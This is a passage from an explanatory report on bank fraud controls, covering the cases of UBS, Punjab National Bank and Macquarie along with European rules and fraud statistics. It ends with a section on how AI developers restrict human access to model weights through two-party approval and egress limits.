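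### Market Watch 29

The FSA published a follow-up in *Market Watch* 29 on 30 October 2008, according to the law firm Katten's newsletter, *UK Financial Services Regulatory Developments* (2008). By then many banks had begun to improve their controls. They had found possible gaps in their controls over mandatory leave, access to computer systems, and cancelled or corrected trades.

Because Kerviel had gone undetected for so long, the regulator now focused on faster detection. According to *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls*, its suggestions included doing month-end checks every day. A month-end check cannot catch a false entry that a trader makes on the 3rd and removes on the 28th.

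The FSA also advised banks to investigate large differences between the change in a position's recorded value and the change in margin. If a desk's books show that its futures lost $1 million yesterday, but the clearing house has asked for another $40 million in cash, the desk may hold an unrecorded position. A clerk can notice the gap without understanding the trader's strategy. A similar comparison at Barings would have exposed Leeson.

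Banks were also to consider testing their defences against fraud regularly, and to review relationships between their traders and the people they traded with.

In a 2008 letter to bank chief executives, Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, complained that product control, the finance team that checks traders' reported profits, was not challenging the trading floor, The Independent reported. Sants had also noticed banks cutting costs in the middle and back offices, and urged them to think carefully before cutting jobs among the staff who checked valuations.

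### Seventeen European principles

In December 2009 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which brought together the EU's national bank supervisors, issued draft guidelines on managing operational risk in market-related activities. It issued the final version on 12 October 2010. The guidelines, published in Polish as *Wytyczne dotyczące zarządzania ryzykiem operacyjnym w działalności związanej z rynkiem* (2010), have 17 principles, with five on governance, ten on internal controls and two on reporting. National supervisors were to put them into effect by 30 June 2011, with lighter demands on smaller and simpler banks.

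Under Principle 3, managers and control staff need enough knowledge of trading, authority and motivation to mount "an effective challenge" to what traders do, in the English wording of the Maltese regulator MFSA's *Principles for the Management of Operational Risk in Market-Related Activities* (2011). At least one of the people who checked Kerviel had lacked the understanding, and those who checked Rusnak had lacked the authority. CEBS wanted banks to pay control staff for doing their own jobs well, regardless of the profits made by the traders they checked.

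Principle 11 covers confirmation, settlement and reconciliation. As a rule, a bank should exchange confirmations for every market trade with the other party's control or support staff. If the full paperwork takes time, the two banks' control staff can establish by phone in the meantime that the trade exists. Each day the bank should compare positions and known cash flows across its own systems and with outside parties, and should include amended or cancelled trades.

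CEBS was particularly strict about internal trades, including those between companies of the same group. It wanted the same level of assurance for these as for trades with outsiders. It said staff should match the two sides of an internal trade every day if the trade involved no margin or delivery that would expose a mistake. Junior staff at National Australia Bank had stopped making this check in 2003.

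Under Principle 12, a bank should reconcile margin with the positions in its books and be able to trace any anomaly to a specific trade and trader. Société Générale's securities team had looked only at the total. CEBS also pointed out that someone may be mismanaging the trading book when a private contract's recorded value and the collateral demanded by the other side differ greatly or move in opposite directions.

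Principle 14 adds limits on *nominal value*, the full face value of trades before any offsetting. A trader who has bought $5 billion of futures and sold $4.95 billion has a net position of only $50 million, which may be well within his limit, but a nominal value of $9.95 billion. Even if the sales are fictitious and the net figure is badly wrong, the nominal figure is large enough to make someone ask what the trader is doing. The limits should cover both internal and external trades.

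Principle 15 covers access to computer systems. Senior managers should approve a formal procedure for granting it, and staff should review it periodically so that each person's access fits their current job. Banks should also test the security of these systems.

Under Principle 16, banks should set thresholds at which staff alert managers, and these should take account of potential losses as well as actual ones. Banks should also have procedures for thoroughly investigating every question from an exchange, broker or other outsider. Société Générale had relied on Kerviel to answer the German exchange's questions.

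### What the banks objected to

Thirteen organisations responded to the first draft. Most agreed with the principles, but some found the detailed text beneath them too prescriptive, according to CEBS's *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010). In *CEBS CP 35 on the management of operational risk in market-related activities* (2010), the British Bankers' Association said that banks should be free to reach the required outcomes in their own ways. It also thought the draft focused too much on rogue traders, who are rare, and too little on everyday risks such as poor systems and sloppy work. The complaint about balance was fair, though daily reconciliation catches honest mistakes as well as fraud.

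CEBS revised the text and held a second consultation in the summer of 2010. It kept all 17 principles but softened much of the detail.

| Subject | First draft | Objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a trade | By the end of the day at the latest | Market practice varies | In good time, with no fixed deadline |
| Resolving confirmation problems | Without involving the front office | Staff need the traders' help | Control staff stay responsible but may ask traders for information |
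| Tracing a trade from trader to counterparty | A full audit trail | Very burdensome to build | Banks may assemble the trail on request |
| Limits on nominal value | Set for each trader | Banks control positions by product or portfolio | Traders are one example of where to set limits |
| Fraud tests | Regular testing | Fake deals in live systems create risks of their own | Testing remains an example, but CEBS does not expect regular tests with fake deals |

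Respondents warned that national laws might not allow a compulsory two-week holiday. CEBS replied that a desk holiday would also be enough if it kept the employee out of the front-office systems. The final text describes an absence of at least two consecutive weeks as good practice. During that time, traders may not use mobile devices to reach the trading systems, and someone else must value their positions.

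The change on confirmation problems mattered most, because it let traders take part again in checking their own trades. It was hard to avoid, since a trader often knows why two records differ. But once control staff are allowed to ask the trader for an explanation, the check works only if they verify the answer. The British Bankers' Association objected to dozens of passages, but its only comment on Principle 3, which covers challenging traders, was that it agreed.

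Industry sources called the second draft "an improvement", according to FX Markets' *Cebs issues finalised guidelines on op risk in market activities*. Sam Lee, head of operational risk in Europe at Royal Bank of Canada, told FX Markets that the final paper was useful, but only a starting point that left national regulators room to go further.

### Whether the guidelines still apply

The guidelines appear to remain in force. The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS in 2011. A bank later asked the EBA whether a different CEBS guideline, on large exposures, still applied after the underlying law had changed. The EBA's reply, *Applicability of the Guidelines of the Committee of European Banking Supervisors*, says that CEBS guidelines are "still applicable unless expressly repealed".

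In October 2023 someone asked the same question about the 2010 trading guidelines. The EBA rejected it in April 2024, saying its earlier answer had already dealt with the matter. The EBA has therefore not explicitly confirmed the point, but its reasoning covers these guidelines too, and it lists them as final.

CEBS stressed that its guidelines were neither directives nor regulations, so a bank that departs from them does not automatically break the law. National supervisors put the guidelines into practice, and either comply with each part or explain why they do not.

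### UBS reviews itself

In July 2008, UBS's operational risk team responded to the loss at Société Générale by looking for weaknesses that a rogue trader could use, taking *Market Watch* 25 into account. According to the *Final Notice* (2012) in which the FSA fined UBS, the team accepted that no bank could rule out unauthorised trading altogether, but found no weakness that a trader could exploit systematically over a long period.

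The team did find some lesser problems. Reports on cancelled and amended trades did not identify abnormal patterns, supervisors on the trading floor lacked useful information, and the support and control departments did not challenge traders enough. The team also suggested a separate review of the business that traded *exchange-traded funds* (ETFs), because that business was more complex. An ETF is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange, and it often tracks a share index.

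UBS showed these findings to the FSA, which was satisfied with the bank's plans to fix the problems. In December 2010 the bank checked its progress. It had installed a system, the Supervisory Control Portal, to send supervisors reports and alerts about unusual trades. It believed "communication and training" had solved the lack of challenge. It also dropped the idea of a separate ETF review because internal auditors had recently included the ETF desk in an audit.

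Kweku Adoboli worked on that desk. The later investigation traced his unauthorised trading and its concealment back to December 2008, five months after the first review. The amounts were much smaller then than in 2011, but he had been hiding trades for two years when UBS concluded that it had dealt with the weaknesses.

The bank's reviewers could show that they had installed a system and trained people. But they needed to know whether a junior employee would now reject a trader's explanation, and they could not learn that from training records. They might have found out through a test, for example by having an auditor plant a harmless discrepancy with a weak excuse and watch what the staff did.

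In June 2010, internal auditors found that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed, and that nobody in compliance monitored how supervisors used the new system when it produced irregular alerts. But the auditors rated these issues as medium risk, so the board's committees did not hear about them, and the auditors could close them by reviewing documents, without testing the fix. In July 2011 they raised a more serious concern about whether the system was receiving complete data. Managers had until 31 December to act on it, but UBS discovered the losses on 14 September.

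### Three ways to hide a futures position

Adoboli's desk could carry up to $50 million of net risk overnight and $100 million during the day. Most of the $2.3 billion loss came from exchange-traded futures on share indices. An independent firm investigated at the request of the British and Swiss regulators, and the FSA agreed with its main findings. The FSA described three ways false or late entries had disguised the real positions.

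The first used internal trades with only one side. When one desk sells futures to another, the bank should record a sale for the first and a purchase for the second. UBS's front-office risk system did not require this. A trader could enter a sale to a counterparty called "internal", without naming a desk, and the system did not create the matching purchase.

A one-sided sale could therefore cancel a real loss on paper, much as one-sided option trades had inflated profits at National Australia Bank. If the system had required a second desk to take the other side, the matching loss would have shown up there, and that desk's traders would have complained.

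The second method was late booking. Real futures trades went into the settlement system but reached the front-office risk system late. If a trader buys futures on Monday and they fall by evening, a delay until Tuesday keeps the loss out of Monday's profit figure. Until the trade reaches the risk system, the records in the two systems don't match, and someone comparing them can find the discrepancy.

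The third method used fictitious ETF trades, some with a deferred settlement date. Deferring settlement delays the point at which anyone would notice that the cash or shares were missing, much as Kerviel's delayed start dates did. Some of the trades had prices away from the market, and some prices changed after entry. UBS had no automatic filter for unusual prices or very large trades. A trader could also change a price in the risk system without changing it in the system that first recorded the deal.

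Software that refused one-sided internal trades would have prevented part of this, because it would not have depended on a clerk's courage or on what the trader told the clerk. The daily matching of internal trades that the European guidelines called for would also have helped. But UBS did reconcile its internal trades, and its staff found some of the false ones.

### What the checks found in the summer of 2011

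Two internal reconciliations by the operations division revealed futures trades that had no internal counterparty. One trade appeared as an exception in the daily reconciliation from mid-July until August. A junior employee accepted Adoboli's explanation without further analysis and did not tell a superior. Adoboli then reversed the position and the exception disappeared. Because operations had cleared the exception without investigating, product control never heard about it.

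The employee could have checked the explanation by asking which desk was on the other side and calling it. This would have been easier than Allfirst's night-time calls to Asia, and it would have shown that there was no such desk.

Operations did report some breaks to Adoboli's managers. On 8 August it told them the desk had booked external futures late. His supervisor replied that he had spoken to Adoboli, who would deal with the positions that day, but did not ask how the positions had arisen. On 19 August the supervisor learned about breaks on the one-sided internal futures. Adoboli said he was building a position for an ETF provider and had been too busy to enter the ETF trades, so he had used internal futures to represent the risk. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable but did not properly investigate whether his explanation was true.

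Adoboli also asked product control to leave amounts out of the profit and loss figures. The team could *suspend* or adjust a gain or loss while someone corrected a booking error or waited for a price. In August 2011 he asked for suspensions worth $1.6 billion, about thirty times the desk's net revenue for the second quarter. The junior product controller did not escalate them or challenge them adequately. Until 18 August the daily profit report did not show suspensions separately, so a senior reader could not have seen the total there.

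The month-end balance sheet check for July found a break of 209 million Swiss francs on the desk. The break was still open when the check closed on 11 August, and staff escalated it to senior people in the trading division on 19 August. On 24 August the bank formally asked Adoboli to explain it. A finance committee on operational risk then discussed the break and concluded that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared it on 31 August, and the next day operations confirmed that the positions were flat. Two weeks later UBS learned of the unauthorised trading.

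This break is the more troubling failure because it went much further up the bank than the others. Junior staff had found it, reported it and kept asking about it for weeks. The people who finally considered it were senior enough to demand evidence from outside the desk. Escalation is of limited use if the last person in the chain also relies on the trader's account.

UBS had presented the Supervisory Control Portal in 2010 as the answer to several weaknesses. The portal could produce reports on cancelled, amended and late trades for a supervisor to approve, but after Adoboli's desk moved to a new division in April 2011, these reports did not reach his new supervisor. His old supervisor had sat close to the desk in London, while the new one was in the United States. The reports on ETF trades kept going to the old supervisor. The reports on futures did not work until 26 August, and from then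 on they went only to the desk's own traders.

Operations staff could also flag an item in the system for a supervisor's attention. They appear never to have done so, though the system generated many alerts.

Managers had other reasons to ask questions. The desk's net revenue was $9 million in all of 2010, then $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Managers expected some increase because the desk now had higher risk limits, but revenue had grown several times faster than the limits. Between 23 June and 15 July the desk broke its risk limits four times. On one occasion the supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit while reminding them that they needed permission to exceed the limit.

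The margin on the futures might have been another clue, since in 2008 the FSA had urged banks to compare margin demands with recorded profits. The FSA did not report whether anyone at UBS did this.

### Staff who saw their job as helping traders

UBS had separated its departments. Operations confirmed and reconciled trades, product control checked profits, and risk, compliance and internal audit were also separate. But the FSA found that operations acted as a "facilitation division" and had no specific mandate to control risk. Its staff worked closely with the traders to clear breaks, and had a culture of helping them based on what they said. Managers' reports on operations mostly covered efficiency, with no analysis of patterns that might point to a particular trader.

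A division that works this way will treat a closed break as a success, as Société Générale's back office did. The quickest way to close a break is to ask the trader what happened and let him correct the entry. That is fine if he made an honest mistake, but if he has hidden a loss, asking him warns him that someone has noticed and gives him time to move it elsewhere.

Some middle-office staff also hoped for jobs in the front office. The investigators thought this may have led them to act in the traders' interests, but did not look at particular individuals and so did not establish that it had. The European supervisors had tried to separate such employees' pay from the traders' results. Hopes of promotion are harder to regulate, since an employee may be checking the trades of his next boss.

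The junior staff had come to expect breaks from the ETF desk because it had a history of producing many. Escalating every one would have annoyed the traders and overwhelmed the managers, so a threshold based on size would have been more practical. A request to suspend hundreds of millions of dollars should have gone to someone senior, with evidence from another source, even if nobody suspected Adoboli of fraud.

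### The fine and the verdict

The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million on 25 November 2012. It first set the penalty at £42.4 million, based on 15 per cent of a year's revenue in the trading division, then cut it by 30 per cent because the bank settled early. UBS had broken two of the regulator's general principles, which required adequate risk management systems and skill, care and diligence.

The FSA counted the length of the concealment, which had gone on since December 2008, against UBS. It also counted a 2009 fine it had imposed on the bank's London wealth management business for poor supervision and a failure to challenge employees. In the bank's favour, no clients had lost money, and UBS had reported the problem promptly and cooperated fully. UBS had also clawed back bonuses and withheld deferred pay worth more than £34 million in total from the people concerned. The FSA decided that these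 factors balanced out.

Because UBS settled, no tribunal tested the findings. The FSA had also been satisfied, four years earlier, with the repair of the controls it was now judging. But the dates of the breaks, the size of the suspensions and the misdirected reports are specific facts, and they reflect badly on both the bank and its regulator.

Adoboli's trial had ended five days before the fine. The jury convicted him of two counts of fraud by abuse of position and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. The regulator still described the offsetting trades as fictitious, relying on the independent investigation. Its case against UBS concerned the bank's controls and did not require proving that Adoboli had committed the crime of false accounting.

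## Banking since 2012: payment approvals, recent cases and evidence of effect

In early 2018 Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large Indian bank mostly owned by the government, announced a fraud of about $2 billion that involved no trading. Prosecutors say that staff at one Mumbai branch sent messages promising that PNB would repay loans that other banks made to two groups of jewellery companies. A second person should have approved each message, and staff should have entered each promise in the bank's main ledger, but neither safeguard worked.

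The fullest accounts come from two courts that were not trying the fraud itself. In *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2022), Westminster Magistrates' Court considered whether India had enough evidence to extradite Nirav Modi, the jeweller who allegedly controlled three of the companies. In *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025), the Court of Special Judge (CBI), Greater Mumbai, dropped the charges against one of PNB's executive directors. The main trial has moved slowly. In *Gokulnath Raghu Shetty vs Central Bureau Of Investigation And Anr* (2024), Karnik, a Bombay High Court judge, gave bail to the branch's former deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, because he had spent almost six years in custody without the trial court framing charges. How PNB's systems worked is well documented, but the claims about Shetty and Modi are still allegations.

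### How one message committed the bank

An Indian importer who has to pay a foreign supplier can often borrow more cheaply from a bank abroad than at home. The foreign bank wants a guarantee, so the importer's own bank issues a *letter of undertaking*, a promise to repay the loan with interest if the importer does not.

Westminster Magistrates' Court summarised the proper procedure, as a PNB manager had explained it to investigators. The customer applied with invoices, shipping papers and a quote from the foreign bank. The branch head approved the letter of undertaking if the customer had a large enough credit limit. A customer without one had to deposit 110 per cent of the amount in cash. The foreign exchange department then sent the letter over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions. At the same time, it entered the liability in the ledger and charged the customer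 a commission.

The foreign bank released the money once it received the SWIFT message. It could not see PNB's ledger and had no reason to ask about it. According to *Eyes wide shut*, a February 2018 Reuters report carried by Astro Awani, PNB had not linked its ledger software to SWIFT, so employees had to copy each message into the ledger by hand. If they didn't, PNB owed money that its books did not show.

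### The missing entries

Prosecutors say that between 2011 and 2017 branch staff issued 1,214 letters for Modi's companies, worth $3.73 billion, without credit limits, cash deposits or ledger entries. The companies repaid most of the loans, largely with money borrowed on newer letters, which the Westminster judge called a "Ponzi-like" structure. When the borrowing stopped, 150 letters from February to May 2017 were unpaid, worth about $1 billion. The Bombay High Court's companion order, *Gokulnath Raghu Shetty vs. Central Bureau of Investigation* (2024), puts the sum alleged in a second case, over companies linked to Modi's uncle Mehul Choksi, at ₹7,080.86 crore, or about $1.1 billion.

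The paperwork was missing too. A messenger for Modi's group told investigators that he delivered each set of documents to Shetty, and that Shetty gave the bank's originals back to him a few days later. The branch should have charged ₹237 crore ($37 million) in commission on the 150 letters, but charged less than ₹8 crore.

The foreign banks' money left a trace because it passed through PNB's own accounts at banks abroad. The Hindu's *Choksi firms caused over ₹130-cr. loss in 2017* (2018), which quotes the charge sheet in the Choksi case, describes ten letters issued on one day to the Frankfurt branch of another Indian bank. The letters brought $28,492,170 into PNB's account, and 24 matching payments took out $28,500,203, so the balance changed by only about $8,000. A clerk looking only at the balance would have noticed very little. Matching each receipt to a loan in the ledger would have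 revealed ten receipts with no corresponding loan.

### Who approved the messages

Sending a letter by SWIFT involved three roles: making the message, verifying it and authorising it. For those ten letters, the charge sheet names a junior employee, Manoj Kharat, as both maker and verifier, and Shetty as authoriser.

Other accounts suggest even less separation of duties. Reuters, citing court documents and bank executives, reported that the passwords let Shetty, and at least sometimes a more junior official, both send and approve a message. According to The Tribune, Shetty told investigators that he had illegally obtained a high-level password and shared it with other employees and with directors of Modi's company. No court has tested that claim. Kharat's uncle said that his nephew was only following orders and did not know what he was doing.

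PNB had no independent second check under either account, whether Shetty used both passwords or Kharat typed the messages because his superior told him to and he was in no position to refuse. The system could have recorded two approvals in either case. A senior PNB executive told Reuters that staff in busy branches did each other's work and looked for shortcuts, much as Nash and Poland had warned in 1990 that employees would borrow passwords when the rules held up their work.

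Even an independent approver would also have had to check the customer's credit limit or cash deposit, which the message did not prove.

### How it came out

Shetty retired on 31 May 2017 after seven years in the same post, although PNB normally rotated its staff. In January 2018 Modi's companies asked for new letters worth about $50 million, and a manager insisted on a full cash deposit. The companies replied that they had used a revolving facility for years and would default on the old letters without new ones. The manager then learned of eight letters, worth $44 million and due on 25 January, with no ledger entries or documents. PNB complained to India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) on 29 January.

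A two-week absence might have exposed the scheme earlier, because the branch allegedly issued three or four letters a week on average and the companies needed new ones to repay the old. But Shetty could have issued extra letters before he left, and some of the last ones ran for almost a year. Moving him to another post would have been a stronger safeguard.

Modi's lawyers argued that PNB had given his companies an unsecured facility with the knowledge of senior people at the bank. The Westminster judge found this inherently implausible, given the size of the debt, and inferred that staff had left out the ledger entries to avoid detection. He had to decide only whether a court could convict Modi, not whether he was guilty. In March 2026 the English courts refused to reopen Modi's extradition appeal, according to *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026), a notice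 from Three Raymond Buildings, the barristers' chambers that acted for India.

### Warnings from the central bank

PNB could have closed the gap before staff issued any of the 150 unpaid letters. On 3 August 2016 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, told banks to audit their SWIFT systems. An RBI officer later said banks should have begun comparing SWIFT messages with the ledger every day. A week after the audit instruction, the RBI warned of a similar fraud at another state-owned bank. It advised banks to consider linking SWIFT to the ledger and to require a third level of approval for large transactions.

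PNB's managers discussed the link at a meeting on 9 August. The IT division decided to wait for a planned upgrade of the ledger software, and the chief executive approved the delay on 23 August. In October the RBI sent an urgent questionnaire. According to the Court of Special Judge (CBI), Greater Mumbai, PNB falsely replied that it sent SWIFT messages only after making a ledger entry, and that its branches were reconciling the two. The branch issued the first of the 150 letters less than four months later.

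The executive director's case shows how responsibility for the link was divided. The judge found that he had attended to the RBI's first circular, that the IT division reported to someone else, and that another executive director had taken over international banking before the October questionnaire arrived. The judge found no criminal conduct by him.

The auditors also missed the fraud. The branch's own auditors reported nothing adverse, and one of PNB's external auditors told Reuters that auditors could not detect transactions that were off the books. But auditors could have started with the SWIFT messages and looked for the matching ledger entries. Internal memos reported by Onmanorama (2018) show that in 2012 the branch had not responded to almost half of the observations from its annual inspection. According to The Wire, the RBI later criticised PNB's internal auditors for not commenting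 on the lack of staff rotation.

After the fraud became public, the RBI turned its advice on SWIFT controls into requirements with deadlines. The government told every state-owned bank to link SWIFT to the bank's own ledger, Jha reported in Business Standard. On 13 March 2018 the RBI barred all banks from issuing letters of undertaking (Dawn, *Indian central bank clamps down on credit guarantees*, 2018). A year later it fined PNB ₹20 million, about $280,000, for failing to follow its directions on SWIFT (Reserve Bank of India, 2019).

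The link between the messaging software and the ledger was the most important of these changes. If the software will not send a message until the ledger contains the matching liability, two dishonest employees can still commit the bank, but other departments can see what they have done.

### Macquarie's London branch

In November 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in 2013, fined the London branch of Macquarie, an Australian bank, £13 million. A metals trader, Travis Klein, had recorded 426 fictitious trades between June 2020 and February 2022 to hide his losses. Macquarie lost about $57.8 million when it closed his positions. Traders at other banks had successfully used most of the same methods years before.

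| Check | How Klein avoided it | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Daily profit check | Kept differences below $50,000, the level at which staff had to investigate | Adoboli had amounts left out of UBS's profit figures |
| Matching futures to exchange records | Kept moving clearing dates into the future, because the check excluded such trades | Kerviel used trades with delayed start dates |
| Review of cancelled, amended and backdated trades | Relied on a weekly summary that did not highlight exchange-traded futures | Kerviel cancelled trades before anyone confirmed them |
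| Independent prices | Sent the valuation team 46 falsified broker quotes | Rusnak supplied Allfirst's exchange rates |

Klein knew about the $50,000 threshold because the staff who checked his profits had told him. He also learned to contact junior members of that team individually and to explain discrepancies before anyone asked about them.

In the weekly review, supervisors read only the summary of a report that ran to thousands of lines. They did not notice that Klein was responsible for 70 per cent of his desk's cancelled, amended or backdated entries between June 2020 and December 2021 (9,269 of 13,311). The summary at first excluded exchange-traded futures. Later, software marked them as "explained", on the assumption that the daily matching with exchange records covered them. But that matching left out trades with future clearing dates, so each control had a gap that its designers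 expected the other to fill.

Macquarie had known about several of these weaknesses before Klein's first fictitious trade. By January 2020, two outside reviews had criticised its controls on unauthorised trading, and its internal auditors raised related problems in February. The bank set up a repair project but assigned few dedicated staff to it, and the auditors did not begin formally checking the project until September 2021. UBS had similarly believed in 2010 that it had dealt with weaknesses found two years earlier.

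A routine report on risk limits exposed Klein in February 2022, after he closed a trade and reopened it the same day. He admitted the fraud at a meeting the next day. Macquarie (2024) stressed that it had detected and reported the trading itself. That is true, and the loss was far smaller than at UBS, but detection took 20 months. When setting the fine, the FCA also counted a 2008 warning about unauthorised trading, published in the newsletter *Market Watch*, against the bank, even though the newsletter was never binding.

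In 2026 IDFC First Bank in India received KPMG's review of a somewhat larger fraud, of about ₹646 crore (roughly $70 million), at its Chandigarh branch. Outlook Business' *IDFC First Bank's ₹646 Cr Chandigarh Branch Fraud an Isolated Incident* reports that current and former bank employees had colluded with government officials and other outsiders. The fraud involved neither a trader nor SWIFT. The bank repaid 11 government accounts and two school accounts. Segregation of duties is weak against collusion, and weaker still when some of the customer's own officials take part.

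### The rules now

The Basel Committee's current principles on operational risk, revised in March 2021, still call for segregation of duties. They warn that people with conflicting duties may conceal losses unless the bank has dual controls or other countermeasures. They also recommend two consecutive weeks of leave, regular reconciliation, and a way to identify businesses whose returns look unreasonably high. This last measure applies well to Leeson's supposedly low-risk arbitrage. As before, the principles take effect through national supervisors.

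Britain has made senior bank managers personally accountable. Since March 2016, its Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required each of them to have a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can take action against the manager if they show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime addresses the situation at Barings, where several managers each thought someone else was supervising Leeson. A senior manager may still face no action after a loss. The FCA's *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures* (2024) lists formal notices against only the bank and Klein, though Macquarie reduced the profit share of several senior staff.

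In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks since January 2025. Its detailed rules cover much of what went wrong with PNB's passwords. Banks must avoid giving anyone a combination of access rights that could be used to get around controls, limit shared accounts as far as possible, and be able to identify who performed each action. A revised banking directive, which member states had to apply from January 2026, also requires banks to write down the duties of directors and senior managers and to map who reports to whom. The EU's 2010 guidelines on trading controls appear to remain in force.

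### Does separation reduce losses?

The most widely quoted figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body that surveys its members every two years for its *Report to the Nations*. In the editions from 2018 to 2024, about half or somewhat more of the frauds involved at least two people. The median loss with three or more offenders was roughly four times the median for a lone offender. Organisations that required staff to take leave or rotated jobs had markedly smaller median losses than those that did neither.

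The survey cannot establish that collusion makes fraud worse or that leave makes it less severe, though both may be true. Large frauds may need more people to carry them out. If separation of duties stops lone employees from stealing much, most of the large frauds that remain will involve collusion, so a high share of collusion could mean that separation is working.

Comparisons between organisations with and without a control have a similar problem. Banks that enforce leave probably also have better auditors, more staff and more careful managers, so leave may explain only part of the difference. Segregation of duties is not on the survey's list of anti-fraud controls, so the survey offers no direct comparison between organisations with and without it.

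Differences in detection can distort the figures further. Suppose two companies each suffer five frauds, of $10,000, $20,000, $50,000, $200,000 and $1 million. One has good monitoring and finds all five, so its median loss is $50,000. The other finds only the two largest, so its median is $600,000. The first company appears to lose far less per fraud, although both lost the same amount. In practice, good monitoring may also reduce losses by stopping some frauds early, but the medians cannot separate that benefit from the effect of finding more small frauds.

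The survey omits undetected frauds, because members report only cases that somebody has investigated. This matters especially in trading, where a hidden bet may make money. If Kerviel had stopped at the end of 2007, when he was hiding a profit, and found a way to explain the money, Société Générale might never have discovered what he had done, and he would not appear in data on losses.

Academic work on banks' losses is consistent with the survey and shares some of its limits. In *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions* (2011), Anna Chernobai, Philippe Jorion and Fan Yu studied publicly reported losses from 1980 to 2005. They traced most of the losses to a breakdown of internal control and found that the firms affected tended to be younger and more complex. But someone who investigates a loss will nearly always find a control that failed. To learn how much that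 control reduces risk, a researcher would also need to know how often it failed at banks that lost nothing.

Laboratory experiments can test cause and effect, and their results cast some doubt on whether a second person prevents dishonesty. Jan Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) found that requiring a joint decision in a bribery game made corrupt choices more common. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had pairs of people roll dice in private and paid both partners when they reported the same number. The pairs reported matches almost five times as often as honest players would have, and lied less when their payoffs were not aligned. Unlike bank staff, the participants risked neither their careers nor prison, and nobody reconciled their work afterwards. Still, the results support the old banking advice that a checker should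 not share in the profits of the person being checked.

The individual cases are better evidence about particular checks, because investigators can trace what happened when someone finally carried one out. Phone calls to Asian banks ended Rusnak's fraud within days, and a manager's demand for cash exposed PNB's missing letters within weeks. The cases do not show how much money such checks save across all banks. India's central bank could study this by comparing losses before and after each bank linked SWIFT to its ledger, since the banks probably did so at different times. It would have to leave out letters of undertaking, because it banned them in the same period.

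## How AI developers came to control access to model weights, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have had only a few years to decide who may access their most valuable files, the model weights, whereas banks have had decades to learn from their losses. The first detailed proposals for controlling this access date from 2023, and developers published most of their current rules between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written the most about its controls. This makes it the easiest company to criticise, because outsiders can compare its promises with its own account of what went wrong.

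### The first proposals

In July 2023 Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security*, a post that called for multi-party authorization at companies building the most advanced models. Nobody would have standing access to the most critical systems. An employee who needed access would ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic thought that even small AI companies could do this.

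In 2024 Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They listed 38 kinds of attack and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
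| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND first includes insiders at its third security level, which groups disgruntled employees with criminal gangs and industrial spies. It recommended keeping the weights on a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and running a programme to detect insider threats. Developers now often use RAND's levels to describe how secure they are or hope to become.

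OpenAI described its own controls in June 2024, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. More than one person had to approve access to the storage that held sensitive model weights. OpenAI's research network also blocked outgoing traffic except to a list of approved destinations. This restricts where data may go, unlike an egress limit, which caps how fast data may leave.

In October 2024 Anthropic set out more detailed plans, which it called non-binding and still keeps on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). It intended to remove permanent, high-privilege access to weights, and to require a hardware device, a justification and an employee's approval for temporary access. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. The company also planned to monitor access both manually and automatically, and to plant fake model weights to reveal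 intruders looking for real ones.

### Two-party control, step by step

Anthropic put the approval rule into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the new safeguards, called ASL-3, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but could not rule it out.

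The company focused on weights because someone trying to build a weapon would probably need help many times over a long period, and stolen weights would provide that help.

Under *two-party control*, an employee who needs access to weights goes through four steps:

1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough.
2. The employee gives a reason for needing access.
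3. A second person authorises the request at the time it is made.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Software enforces the sequence. Approvers review each request separately because someone who granted general permission in January would not know what the employee wanted in June. Access also expires, so an engineer does not keep it indefinitely after finishing a job, and the security team has fewer open permissions to watch.

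Anthropic claimed a modest benefit, that an attacker who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights. In its description, Anthropic did not specify whether the second person must come from another team, or what that person should check before agreeing. Both details would be important if the person requesting access were dishonest.

Anthropic also required additional reviews of some changes to its security infrastructure and to repositories containing weights, because someone who can alter the code that guards the weights may not need to ask for access. It required a cryptographic signature on each change and assigned a team to own the most critical code. By 2025 it was using Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that reviews would not slow down its engineers.

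### Limits on how fast data can leave

Anthropic regarded two-party control as established practice at security-conscious organisations, but called its limits on outgoing data (egress limits) more unusual and experimental. These limits rely on the size of the weight files, which is several terabytes for a large model. Security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. The limits do not depend on anyone judging a colleague's honesty, so they could help even after an attacker has got past most other defences.

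In May 2025 the limits were preliminary. Anthropic expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult to take the weights without detection, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting limits had already brought another benefit by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

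These were two of more than 100 new controls. Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security, and at launch 5.2 per cent did.

### "Basic" and "sophisticated" insiders

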